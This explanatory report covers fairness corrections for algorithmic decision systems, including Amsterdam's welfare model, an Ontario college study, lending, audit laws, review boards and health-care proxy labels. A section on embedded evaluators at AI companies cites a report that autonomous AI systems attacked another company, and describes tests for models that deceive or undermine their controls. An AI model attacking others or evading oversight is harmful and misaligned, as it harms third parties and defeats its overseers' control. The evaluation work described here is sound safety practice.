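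The developers then reweighted the records, much as in the example above. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to the others, and among the remaining cases they did the reverse. On the test data, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as expected mathematically. The city had not checked whether applicants had children, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else also grew.

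In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. The city claimed in its register entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally than current practice on almost every sensitive characteristic, and chose cases better than staff did. In September 2025, two years after the pilot, the entry listed the system as out of use but still included both claims.

### The objections and the pilot

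The city had also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. Its members objected from the start. After six months they stopped taking part, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They called it "disproportionate", since only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, though the model looked for incorrect applications, a wider category. Their comments did persuade the developers to use fewer variables and drop age. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a city web page, thanks the council for "valuable input" but doesn't mention that the council asked the city to stop the experiment.

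Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the correction itself. He argued that reweighting by nationality might help migrants on average but leave the model unfair to migrant women, and that if the developers fixed that, it might still be unfair to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each smaller group is harder to test because it has fewer people.

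The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though the register and Lighthouse Reports give different months, and the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It sent more people to investigators than the old screening had, and was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted investigation. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners. Lighthouse Reports says the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applicants because the model had replaced their screening, although the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application as well.

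The model probably recommended too many investigations because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training records were cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is more puzzling, and some of it may be chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. A 22 per cent excess would then mean 146 women wrongly flagged against 120 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in twelve. The pilot is better evidence that the correction had not reliably made the model fair than that it had created a strong new bias.

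Several people on the project wanted to keep testing for perhaps another year. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the project. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What people concluded from Amsterdam

One can read this as a success for the safeguards. The city tested for bias, published its plans, tried the model on a limited number of people and dropped it when it failed. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. On this view, the half a million euros paid for finding the model's flaws before they could do much damage.

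De Zwart and the council think the city asked the wrong question. De Zwart said the city had used everything in the responsible AI toolkit and still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. The objection has since become a wider campaign. Amnesty wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*, an article in the Dutch magazine Binnenlands Bestuur.

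The pilot can't settle this disagreement. The council would still have thought it wrong to score welfare applicants if the model had passed every test, and the model's failure shows only that this model was no good. But the pilot does give reason to doubt that a correction that works on past applications will work on new ones.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, complains that by stopping the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers whose mistakes, by its own analysis, fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. The city had reweighted the model to reduce bias but made no similar correction to the caseworkers' decisions. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council does not dispute that the old system discriminates, and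 says the council had always said so.

### Correcting a model from outside

Amsterdam owned its model and could retrain it, but many public bodies buy theirs under contracts that deny them access to the model's internals. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a buyer can do, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college had bought software that predicts which new students will finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact those predicted not to. The researchers could not experiment on the software in use, so they built a replica. They applied six published corrections without inspecting the replica's internals or retraining it, and tested the results on 42,138 records they had held back.

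In this study, "positive" means that the model predicts success. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom nobody contacts because the model predicted success. A false negative is a student who would have been fine but takes up an adviser's time and may feel singled out. The table shows both kinds of error before and after four of the corrections.

| Correction | Group | Struggling students missed | Successful students flagged |
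|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing predictions with high bias scores, by gender | Women | 56.1% → 83.7% | 3.4% → 0.2% |
| | Men | 40.6% → 73.4% | 6.9% → 0.5% |
| Setting thresholds to flag half of each group, by gender | Women | 56.1% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.7% |
| | Men | 40.6% → 11.8% | 6.9% → 36.5% |
| Replacing predictions judged biased, by residency | International | 56.3% → 77.3% | 1.9% → 1.0% |
| | Domestic | 43.8% → 43.8% | 7.9% → 7.9% |
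| Relabelling borderline cases, by residency | International | 56.3% → 58.2% | 1.9% → 1.7% |
| | Domestic | 43.8% → 38.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% |

As its designers intended, the correction based on bias scores made successful women and men almost equally likely to get a correct prediction. It did this by taking 4,842 students off the advisers' lists, and the published rates imply that roughly 3,400 of them did not go on to finish. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" because the figures on the college's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

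Flagging half of each group found nearly nine in ten struggling students, but at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. Before the correction, the model flagged between 8 and 25 per cent of students, which is about what advisers can handle.

The other two corrections in the table depend on which group is treated as disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions used the smaller one. That group was international students, and the model already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students. Replacing "biased" predictions changed 706 results, all for international students, about four in five of whom were struggling. When the researchers set both methods to favour domestic students instead, one roughly halved the gap in predicted success but missed more struggling domestic students,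 and the other changed nothing.

McConvey and colleagues describe these as corrections that favoured the group already ahead. That is true of predicted success, but being predicted to succeed is a doubtful advantage when students flagged as at risk get help. Before the corrections, struggling international students were the ones the model missed most often. Relabelling borderline cases widened the gap in predicted success, so it counts as a failure by the researchers' measure, but it also put more struggling domestic students on the advisers' lists. Whether those students benefited depends on whether a call from an adviser does more good than harm, and there is limited evidence that such contact keeps students enrolled.

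The remaining two methods changed little. Tuning a single threshold for everyone raised the share of struggling domestic students the model missed from 43.8 to 49.9 per cent, though it wrongly flagged fewer successful ones. Fitting a separate adjustment to each group changed 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency.

Results for very small groups were poor throughout. The test records included only 42 students whose gender the college had recorded as neither male nor female, or not at all. Judging from the rates, 18 of them finished their programmes, and the model had wrongly flagged six of those 18. Relabelling borderline cases reduced the wrong flags to five but caused the model to miss three more struggling students. On a dashboard, the one fewer wrong flag would appear as an improvement of more than five percentage points in correct predictions for successful students.

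These results come from one college and a simulated contract, and the exact error rates are for the replica. The college also counts a student who transfers elsewhere as unsuccessful, so some of the "struggling" students may have been doing well. Because the researchers ruled out retraining, the study is not evidence against corrections by people who control the model. It does give a buyer good reason to ask how many students each kind of error affects before accepting a vendor's fairness score.

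### When a fairer threshold is not enough

The Ontario corrections redistributed a fixed amount of help. In other settings, the decision itself can leave people better or worse off, and then even a well-chosen threshold may widen the gap between groups. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) studies this with a mathematical model of lending.

Each applicant has a probability π of repaying on time, and the lender approves everyone whose π is above a threshold. A borrower's π rises by k if they pay on time and falls by c times k if they pay late. Rejected applicants' π does not change. The expected change in a borrower's π is therefore k × [π − c(1 − π)], which is positive only if π is greater than c/(1 + c).

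Suppose a late payment does twice as much harm as a timely one does good, so that c is 2. The break-even point is about 0.67. With k at 0.05, a borrower with a 90 per cent chance of paying on time gains 0.035 on average, one with a 70 per cent chance gains 0.005, and one with a 50 per cent chance loses 0.025. Lowering the threshold to approve that last borrower would improve the approval figures for a poorer group but make its members worse off.

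Zhang and Hosoi prove that no common threshold will narrow the gap if three conditions hold. First, for any probability of repayment, a smaller share of the better-off group than of the other group falls below it. Second, the lender applies the same threshold to both groups, as American law requires for race and sex in mortgage lending. Third, nobody's probability reaches zero or one in the period. Under these conditions, the better-off group gains at least as much as the other, or loses no more, wherever the lender sets the threshold. Separate thresholds could close the gap, but since each group already does best at the break-even point, they could do so only by holding the better-off group back, without benefiting the other.

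Reducing c does help. If a late payment hurt a borrower only half as much as a timely one helped, the break-even point would fall to 0.33, and the applicant with a 50 per cent chance would gain 0.0125 from a loan. Zhang and Hosoi suggest letting borrowers postpone payments in a crisis and reducing the effect of one late payment on a credit score. A fairness constraint has to be combined with outside measures like these when the groups start far apart and failure does enough damage that approval would harm the people it is meant to include.

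They also simulated who should get the help, using mortgage data from Massachusetts. When c was below 1, the policymaker's choice hardly mattered, because both groups improved anyway. When c was higher and the policymaker had enough resources to reduce it a lot, the best policy was to help everyone. With fewer resources, a policymaker who cared mainly about equal outcomes did best by changing the threshold alone, which in this model means making the better-off group worse off.

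The simulation is only an illustration. Its rejected applicants reapply in every period, and it estimates the risk from a single late payment, which mortgage lenders tend to treat leniently. It also counts the benefits of outside help but not its cost, which favours help over changing the threshold. Still, the break-even formula gives a lender a reason to check what happens to new borrowers who miss a payment before it lowers a threshold in the name of fairness. The lender can reduce its own late fees, but it doesn't control how much a late payment lowers a borrower's credit score.

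## Correcting the process: audits, assessments and review

A pilot showed Amsterdam that its model was flawed, and a college that watched only its dashboard would have missed how the Ontario corrections affected students. Changes to process are meant to make such checks routine. Their effect depends largely on what happens after someone finds a problem.

### What each process requires

The four most common processes take place at different points in a project, and each requires someone with the authority to act on the result.

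| Process | What it requires | When it could stop a project |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | Developers work through software tests, checklists or questions | During development, if the team itself decides to stop |
| Impact assessment | Staff write down whom the system may affect, how, and what they will do about it | Before purchase or launch, if someone has to approve the assessment |
| Audit | An examiner tests the system, or the records about it, against a stated standard | Before launch or at set intervals, if a bad result bars further use |
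| Review board | A group reads the proposal and gives advice or a decision | At any stage where the project needs the board's consent |

In the invented benefits office, developers with a toolkit might compare the model's error rates between districts. An honest impact assessment, written before the office bought the model, would include the fact that a check leaves a household without payments for six weeks. An auditor could later count the households that went without payments needlessly. A board could block the purchase if the office had agreed in advance to be bound by its decision. Without such an agreement, the manager can read all of these documents and carry on as before.

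While the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, Chatham House, a British think tank, wrote that little was in place to ensure that organisations changed their algorithms, or how they used them, after an audit. It still thought audits were worth having, as long as nobody treated them as a solution to every problem.

### An audit that worked

Buolamwini and Gebru could carry out Gender Shades, their 2018 test of face analysis systems, without anyone's consent because the companies sold access to the systems online. They ran photographs through the systems much as a customer would, sent the companies the results, and then published the error rates under the companies' names. In the re-audit later that year, all three companies' systems made far fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women.

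The re-audit also covered Amazon and a smaller American firm, Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Raji and Buolamwini found that Kairos's system misclassified 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Amazon's nearly a third. Amazon's overall error rate was only 8.7 per cent, which might have satisfied a buyer. But 271 of the 1,270 people photographed were darker-skinned women, so the rates imply that this group accounted for about 85 of Amazon's 110 errors, and that the system misclassified about 2.5 per cent of everyone else.

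The named companies did better than the others, which suggests that public naming caused the improvement. But the researchers tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody knows whether those systems had been improving too, and the named companies may already have had new versions on the way. The re-audit does show that the named companies could fix most of the problem within months, which made the remaining errors harder to excuse.

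Face recognition matches a face to a particular person, which is a different task from guessing someone's gender. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often in some ethnic groups as in others. With good mugshots, the best algorithms now miss the right person in well under 1 per cent of searches, even in a database of millions. They do worse with the blurred or badly lit pictures that the police often have.

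Better accuracy also leaves some harms untouched. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched a grainy shop camera image to his driving licence photograph. A better algorithm might have prevented his arrest, but so might officers who treated the match as a lead to check. Greater accuracy also doesn't help people who object to being identified at a protest, which is partly why some places have banned police from using the software.

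In 2022, after reviewing its products against a new internal standard, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature, along with others that inferred age and emotion. By then, the feature's error rate for darker-skinned women had been low for years. Microsoft said it was concerned that people could use such guesses to stereotype others or unfairly deny them services. That objection is to how the guesses are used, so it would apply even to a perfectly accurate system.

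### New York City's audit law

Gender Shades depended on researchers who chose to do the work and companies that cared about the publicity. New York City tried to make audits compulsory. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, must publish a summary of the results, and must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

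The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.5, well below the regulators' 80 per cent guideline. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish this result and keep using the tool. The law also does not require the auditor to consider age or disability, or to check whether the scores relate to job performance.

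Few employers published even that much. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have had no such software, and others may have decided that theirs did not count, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or outweighs the other criteria. Employers make that decision privately, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was due, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

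The city was doing little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city department responsible for enforcement. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right office. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

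Better enforcement would presumably produce more published audits, but it would do less to change employers' incentives. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while one that decides its tool is exempt publishes nothing. The companies in Gender Shades had no legal duty to be audited, but they could not prevent a determined outsider from testing their face analysis products. In New York, by contrast, the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and holds most of the data.

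### What toolkits leave out

An audit usually happens after an organisation has paid for the system. Toolkits come earlier and could prompt the organisation to ask whether to build it at all. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined 27 toolkits for AI ethics and found that most treated ethics as technical work for individual developers. Many told developers to consult the people a system would affect, but offered little help with doing so or with persuading a manager to accept the answer. People who use such toolkits generally already have a project to improve, so they may not consider whether to build it.

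The decisions that matter may be ones made before the system was in use. Chappidi and Singh (2026) observe in *To Build or Not to Build?* that research on responsible AI mostly studies systems in use, and that a fairness test may not reveal a mistake in how the developers defined the problem. In the benefits office, for example, if a badly worded form causes most overpayments, a toolkit can help make the model equally accurate for every district without anyone noticing the problem with the form.

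Kawakami and colleagues tried to fill the gap with *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), a set of questions for public agencies to discuss before a project begins. They wrote the questions with managers, developers, frontline staff and community advocates from four American public agencies and three advocacy groups. The questions cover what the agency wants to achieve, whether suitable data exist, what the law allows, and who will look after the system later. The answers to several of them could lead an agency to drop the idea. The guidebook relies on managers to hold the discussion and take it seriously, and Kawakami and colleagues did not test, while developing it, whether agencies that use it make better choices.

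Chappidi and Singh describe a separate interview study in which Kawakami and colleagues found that pressure from outside organisations critically influenced whether American agencies adopted AI tools. A list of good questions won't remove that pressure, though an official who wants to resist it might be able to cite the list.

### Who can act on a concern

Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people in software and interviewed 21 for *It's about Power* (2023), the main study behind Ruster's point that staff often lack the power to act on problems. They found that engineers could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist. Toolkits and checklists would be most useful if the main difficulty were that developers fail to notice such concerns.

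The interviewees said they could respond by proposing a change to the software, making a business case for preventing the harm, or refusing the work, openly or by quietly avoiding it. A few considered legal action or organising with colleagues. Many did nothing because they could not afford to lose the job, feared that other employers would blacklist them, or needed the job to keep a visa. Some people found it hard to raise an objection among friends, so a friendly workplace did not necessarily help. Some remote workers found it easier to object because they had fewer social ties to risk.

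For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in companies. Much of this work was voluntary or did not count towards promotion, and companies often acted only after something catastrophic appeared in the press. Successful efforts tended to depend on one person's energy and connections, so they could end when that person left. The interviewees thought it helped to have a set route for taking concerns to senior managers and to build reviews into the normal product release schedule. But some companies had overcorrected by setting targets for responsible work that were so rigid they put people off.

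Both studies rely on what people said about their own workplaces, and people with frustrating experiences may have been more willing to take part, so the studies can't show how often concerns go unaddressed. But their findings fit an older pattern that Ruster draws from business research. When Weaver, Treviño and Cochran reviewed the 1,000 largest American companies of 1994, most had adopted low-cost measures such as ethics codes, but the companies varied greatly in whether they put these measures into practice.

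Madaio and colleagues concluded in 2020 that fairness checklists can give individuals more confidence to speak up, provided the checklists fit the way a team already works and the organisation supports them. A checklist can also require a named manager to sign an answer to each objection before a product ships. An engineer then doesn't need the courage to stop the launch, because it can't go ahead unless the manager is willing to sign.

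### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have less to lose by objecting than a company's own employees do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise, and that autonomous OpenAI systems had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began its own arrangement in October with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be accountable to the public for its decisions but could not publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

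Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops and office space. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) quotes the terms on which they publish. Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

OpenAI announced four evaluators in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their conditions in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz's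 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects further terms from the companies' statements.

| Evaluator | What its staff may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto but can remove material in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data; METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified |
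| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with related training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; anything learned from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including the reasoning they write out before answering, and selected internal tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can ask to remove other non-public information |

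The other two OpenAI projects differ in how independent they are. METR will set its own priorities, within agreed limits, as it looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers so they can make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

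Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an unapproved OpenAI employee contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantial conversation. That could discourage worried engineers like those Widder and colleagues interviewed. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

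None of these terms gives an evaluator the power to halt training or block a release. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can issue binding orders. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees.

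Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even evaluators with full legal powers would have no agreed standard for a company to pass or fail, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes part of this, saying that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

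Publication can still have an effect. NPR reports that METR's November findings on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models led to calls for regulation. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. The committee has the authority to hold back a release, but the first projects have barely begun, so it is not known whether it would use it.

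### Giving a review the power to stop a use

A board without binding powers can sometimes stop a project, but only for as long as the company agrees. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon accepted the advice. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, the company announced that it would develop them anyway. Nine of the board's members resigned, and Axon paused the project. In late 2025, about six years after Axon accepted the board's advice on the cameras, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition.

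Some governments require a review before a system can be used. A Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated decision system. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels. The department's most senior official must approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve one at the fourth. If approval is refused, the project ends.

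Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, US federal agencies must stop using any "high-impact" AI system that does not meet minimum requirements, which include testing before use and an impact assessment. A missing assessment is enough to require an agency to stop, without anyone having to make a case for it. The agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver but must justify it in writing, which at least identifies who decided to continue.

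Both rules share a weakness with New York's. The Canadian department answers the questions that set its system's impact level, and the American agency decides whether its system is high-impact, so either can avoid the strictest review by understating the system's impact. Someone outside the project needs to check that first decision. An official who can refuse a system only for failing a fairness test would have had to approve Amsterdam's model if the correction had worked, however strongly the Participation Council objected to scoring welfare applicants. To stop a use because of such an objection, a reviewer needs the authority to judge the system's purpose as well as its test results, and needs to hear from the people affected before the organisation has spent its money.

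## Changing what the system is trained to predict or maximise

A reviewer with full power to stop a system may still approve one that predicts the wrong thing, because most tests compare a model's predictions with the outcome its developers chose. A model can pass these tests even if that outcome was a poor choice. Choosing a different outcome to predict often takes little effort, and it can change who gets help far more than changing the threshold would.

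### How an aim becomes a number

An organisation usually starts with an aim that its records don't measure, such as helping the patients who would benefit most. But a model can learn only from a quantity recorded for every past case. Developers therefore choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the aim, as the model's target, or label. Data scientists call this step problem formulation.

American health systems made several such substitutions when choosing patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They wanted to find the patients the programme would help most. This benefit is hard to measure because it requires comparing how each patient would fare with and without the programme. So they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and measured need by the cost of care. A model could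 then use one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's costs the following year.

Using cost as a proxy for medical need is reasonable, since sicker patients tend to cost more, and an imperfect proxy is not always harmful. If costs understated everyone's needs by a fifth, the model would still rank patients in the right order. A proxy becomes harmful when it understates need more for some people than for others. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year in one group but only $1,500 in another, whose members have more trouble getting to a doctor. Someone with four illnesses in the second group costs the same as someone with three in the first, so a model that predicts costs perfectly will treat them alike. More data will not fix this, because the model already predicts costs correctly.

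### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial product. They studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for its care programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

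Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

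The bias came from the gap between illness and spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Transport, work and childcare can keep poorer patients from seeing a doctor even when they have insurance. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors perceive Black patients differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor.

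### What a new label changed

To show how much the bias mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing it entirely. They replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above that cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No hospital could select patients this way, because the simulation relies on the illnesses that patients turned out to have.

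The researchers also trained three new models, which a hospital could do too. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The models differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| What the model predicts | Black patients, as a share of those selected | Selected patients' share of all costs | Selected patients' share of all active chronic conditions |
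|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, though it remained far below the 46.5 per cent in the simulation. Predicting avoidable cost might suit a hospital that mainly wants to save money. Care programmes save money mostly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, so avoidable cost fits that aim better than total cost does. Predicting it also selects more Black patients than predicting total cost.

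The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

This is a large effect for a change that kept the same patients, input data and training method. But Black patients still received less care for the same illnesses, and if the programme had no more places, a sicker Black patient could gain one only if a healthier White patient lost it. The study measured who would be selected and did not follow patients to see whether their health improved. A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. People who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than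 they are.

Doctors at the hospital already reviewed many of the scores before patients enrolled, but this safeguard made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. In the Five Ps, giving people the power to overrule a model is a deeper change than adjusting the model, but here the adjustment would have raised the share of Black patients more.

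### Whether fairness reduces accuracy

A hospital might defend the old algorithm by saying that a fairer one would be less accurate. Under American law, an organisation can sometimes keep a policy that disadvantages one racial group if the policy serves a legitimate interest and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest equally well.

In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested that defence with data on 48,784 patients. They split the data in half, trained a model on one half to predict chronic conditions, and compared its choices with the old algorithm's on the other half. They counted the model as more accurate if it selected sicker Black patients and sicker White patients than the old algorithm did, and as fairer if the two selected groups were closer to equally ill.

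The new model selected patients with more chronic conditions from both groups and narrowed the gap between the groups by about four-fifths. Over seven random splits of the data, the Black patients selected by the old algorithm had an average of 6.5 chronic conditions and the White patients 5.1. For the new model, the averages were 7.6 and 7.4. After allowing for chance, Auerbach and colleagues conclude that a hospital could reduce the disparity by up to 64 per cent without losing accuracy for either group.

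When the researchers instead defined accuracy as finding the patients who would cost the most, they could no longer show that any alternative was better on both measures. A better alternative may still exist, because they had trained their candidate model to predict illness, and one designed around costs might have done better.

Whether fairness involved a trade-off therefore depends on what the hospital wanted. The old label suited a hospital that wanted to find the most expensive patients. But if the hospital wanted to help the sickest patients, the label was a mistake, and correcting it served both groups.

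### How a feed ranks posts

A social media company may be more like the second hospital, because the quantity its algorithm maximises also brings in money. When someone opens the app, the algorithm gathers candidate posts, predicts how likely the person is to react to each one, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

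A company that combines such predictions has to decide how much each reaction counts. Suppose a reply counts ten times as much as a like. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A post with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. The second post goes higher in the feed although it is less likely to get a like, and its replies may be angry.

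Engagement is a proxy for what users want to see as well as for advertising revenue. Developers who train chatbots on users' approval rely on a similar proxy. Milli and colleagues tested how well engagement reflects what users want. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated every tweet without being told which set it came from.

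The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually vary; researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.) Overall, users were slightly more likely to want tweets like the algorithm's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what users wanted overall, but a poor one for politics. These are reactions to single tweets, so they do not show whether the feed has a lasting effect on anyone's views.

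### What could replace engagement

The simplest alternative is chronological order, in which users see the latest posts from accounts they follow. This needs no prediction, though it favours accounts that post often.

A company could instead rank posts by what users say they want to see, known as their stated preference. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting about twenty tweets for each user according to whether the user wanted more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other.

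The researchers avoided much of this side effect by putting the less hostile tweet first whenever a user had rated two tweets equally. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Jia, Lam and colleagues had similarly turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into an objective for ranking posts.

Bridging favours content that people on different sides of a divide approve of. Nabavi and Browne's example is Polis, an online platform for consulting the public. Participants vote on one another's short statements. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements with support in every group.

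Suppose one group has 700 members and another has 300. Statement A has the support of 90 per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller, while statement B has the support of 60 per cent of each. A is more popular, with 660 supporters to B's 600. But a simple bridging score multiplies the two groups' rates of support, so A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.36. A weakness of this method is that it can push down a complaint by the smaller group about how the larger one treats it. If 90 per cent of the smaller group and 10 per cent of the larger supported the complaint, it would also score 0.09.

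### What the feed experiments found

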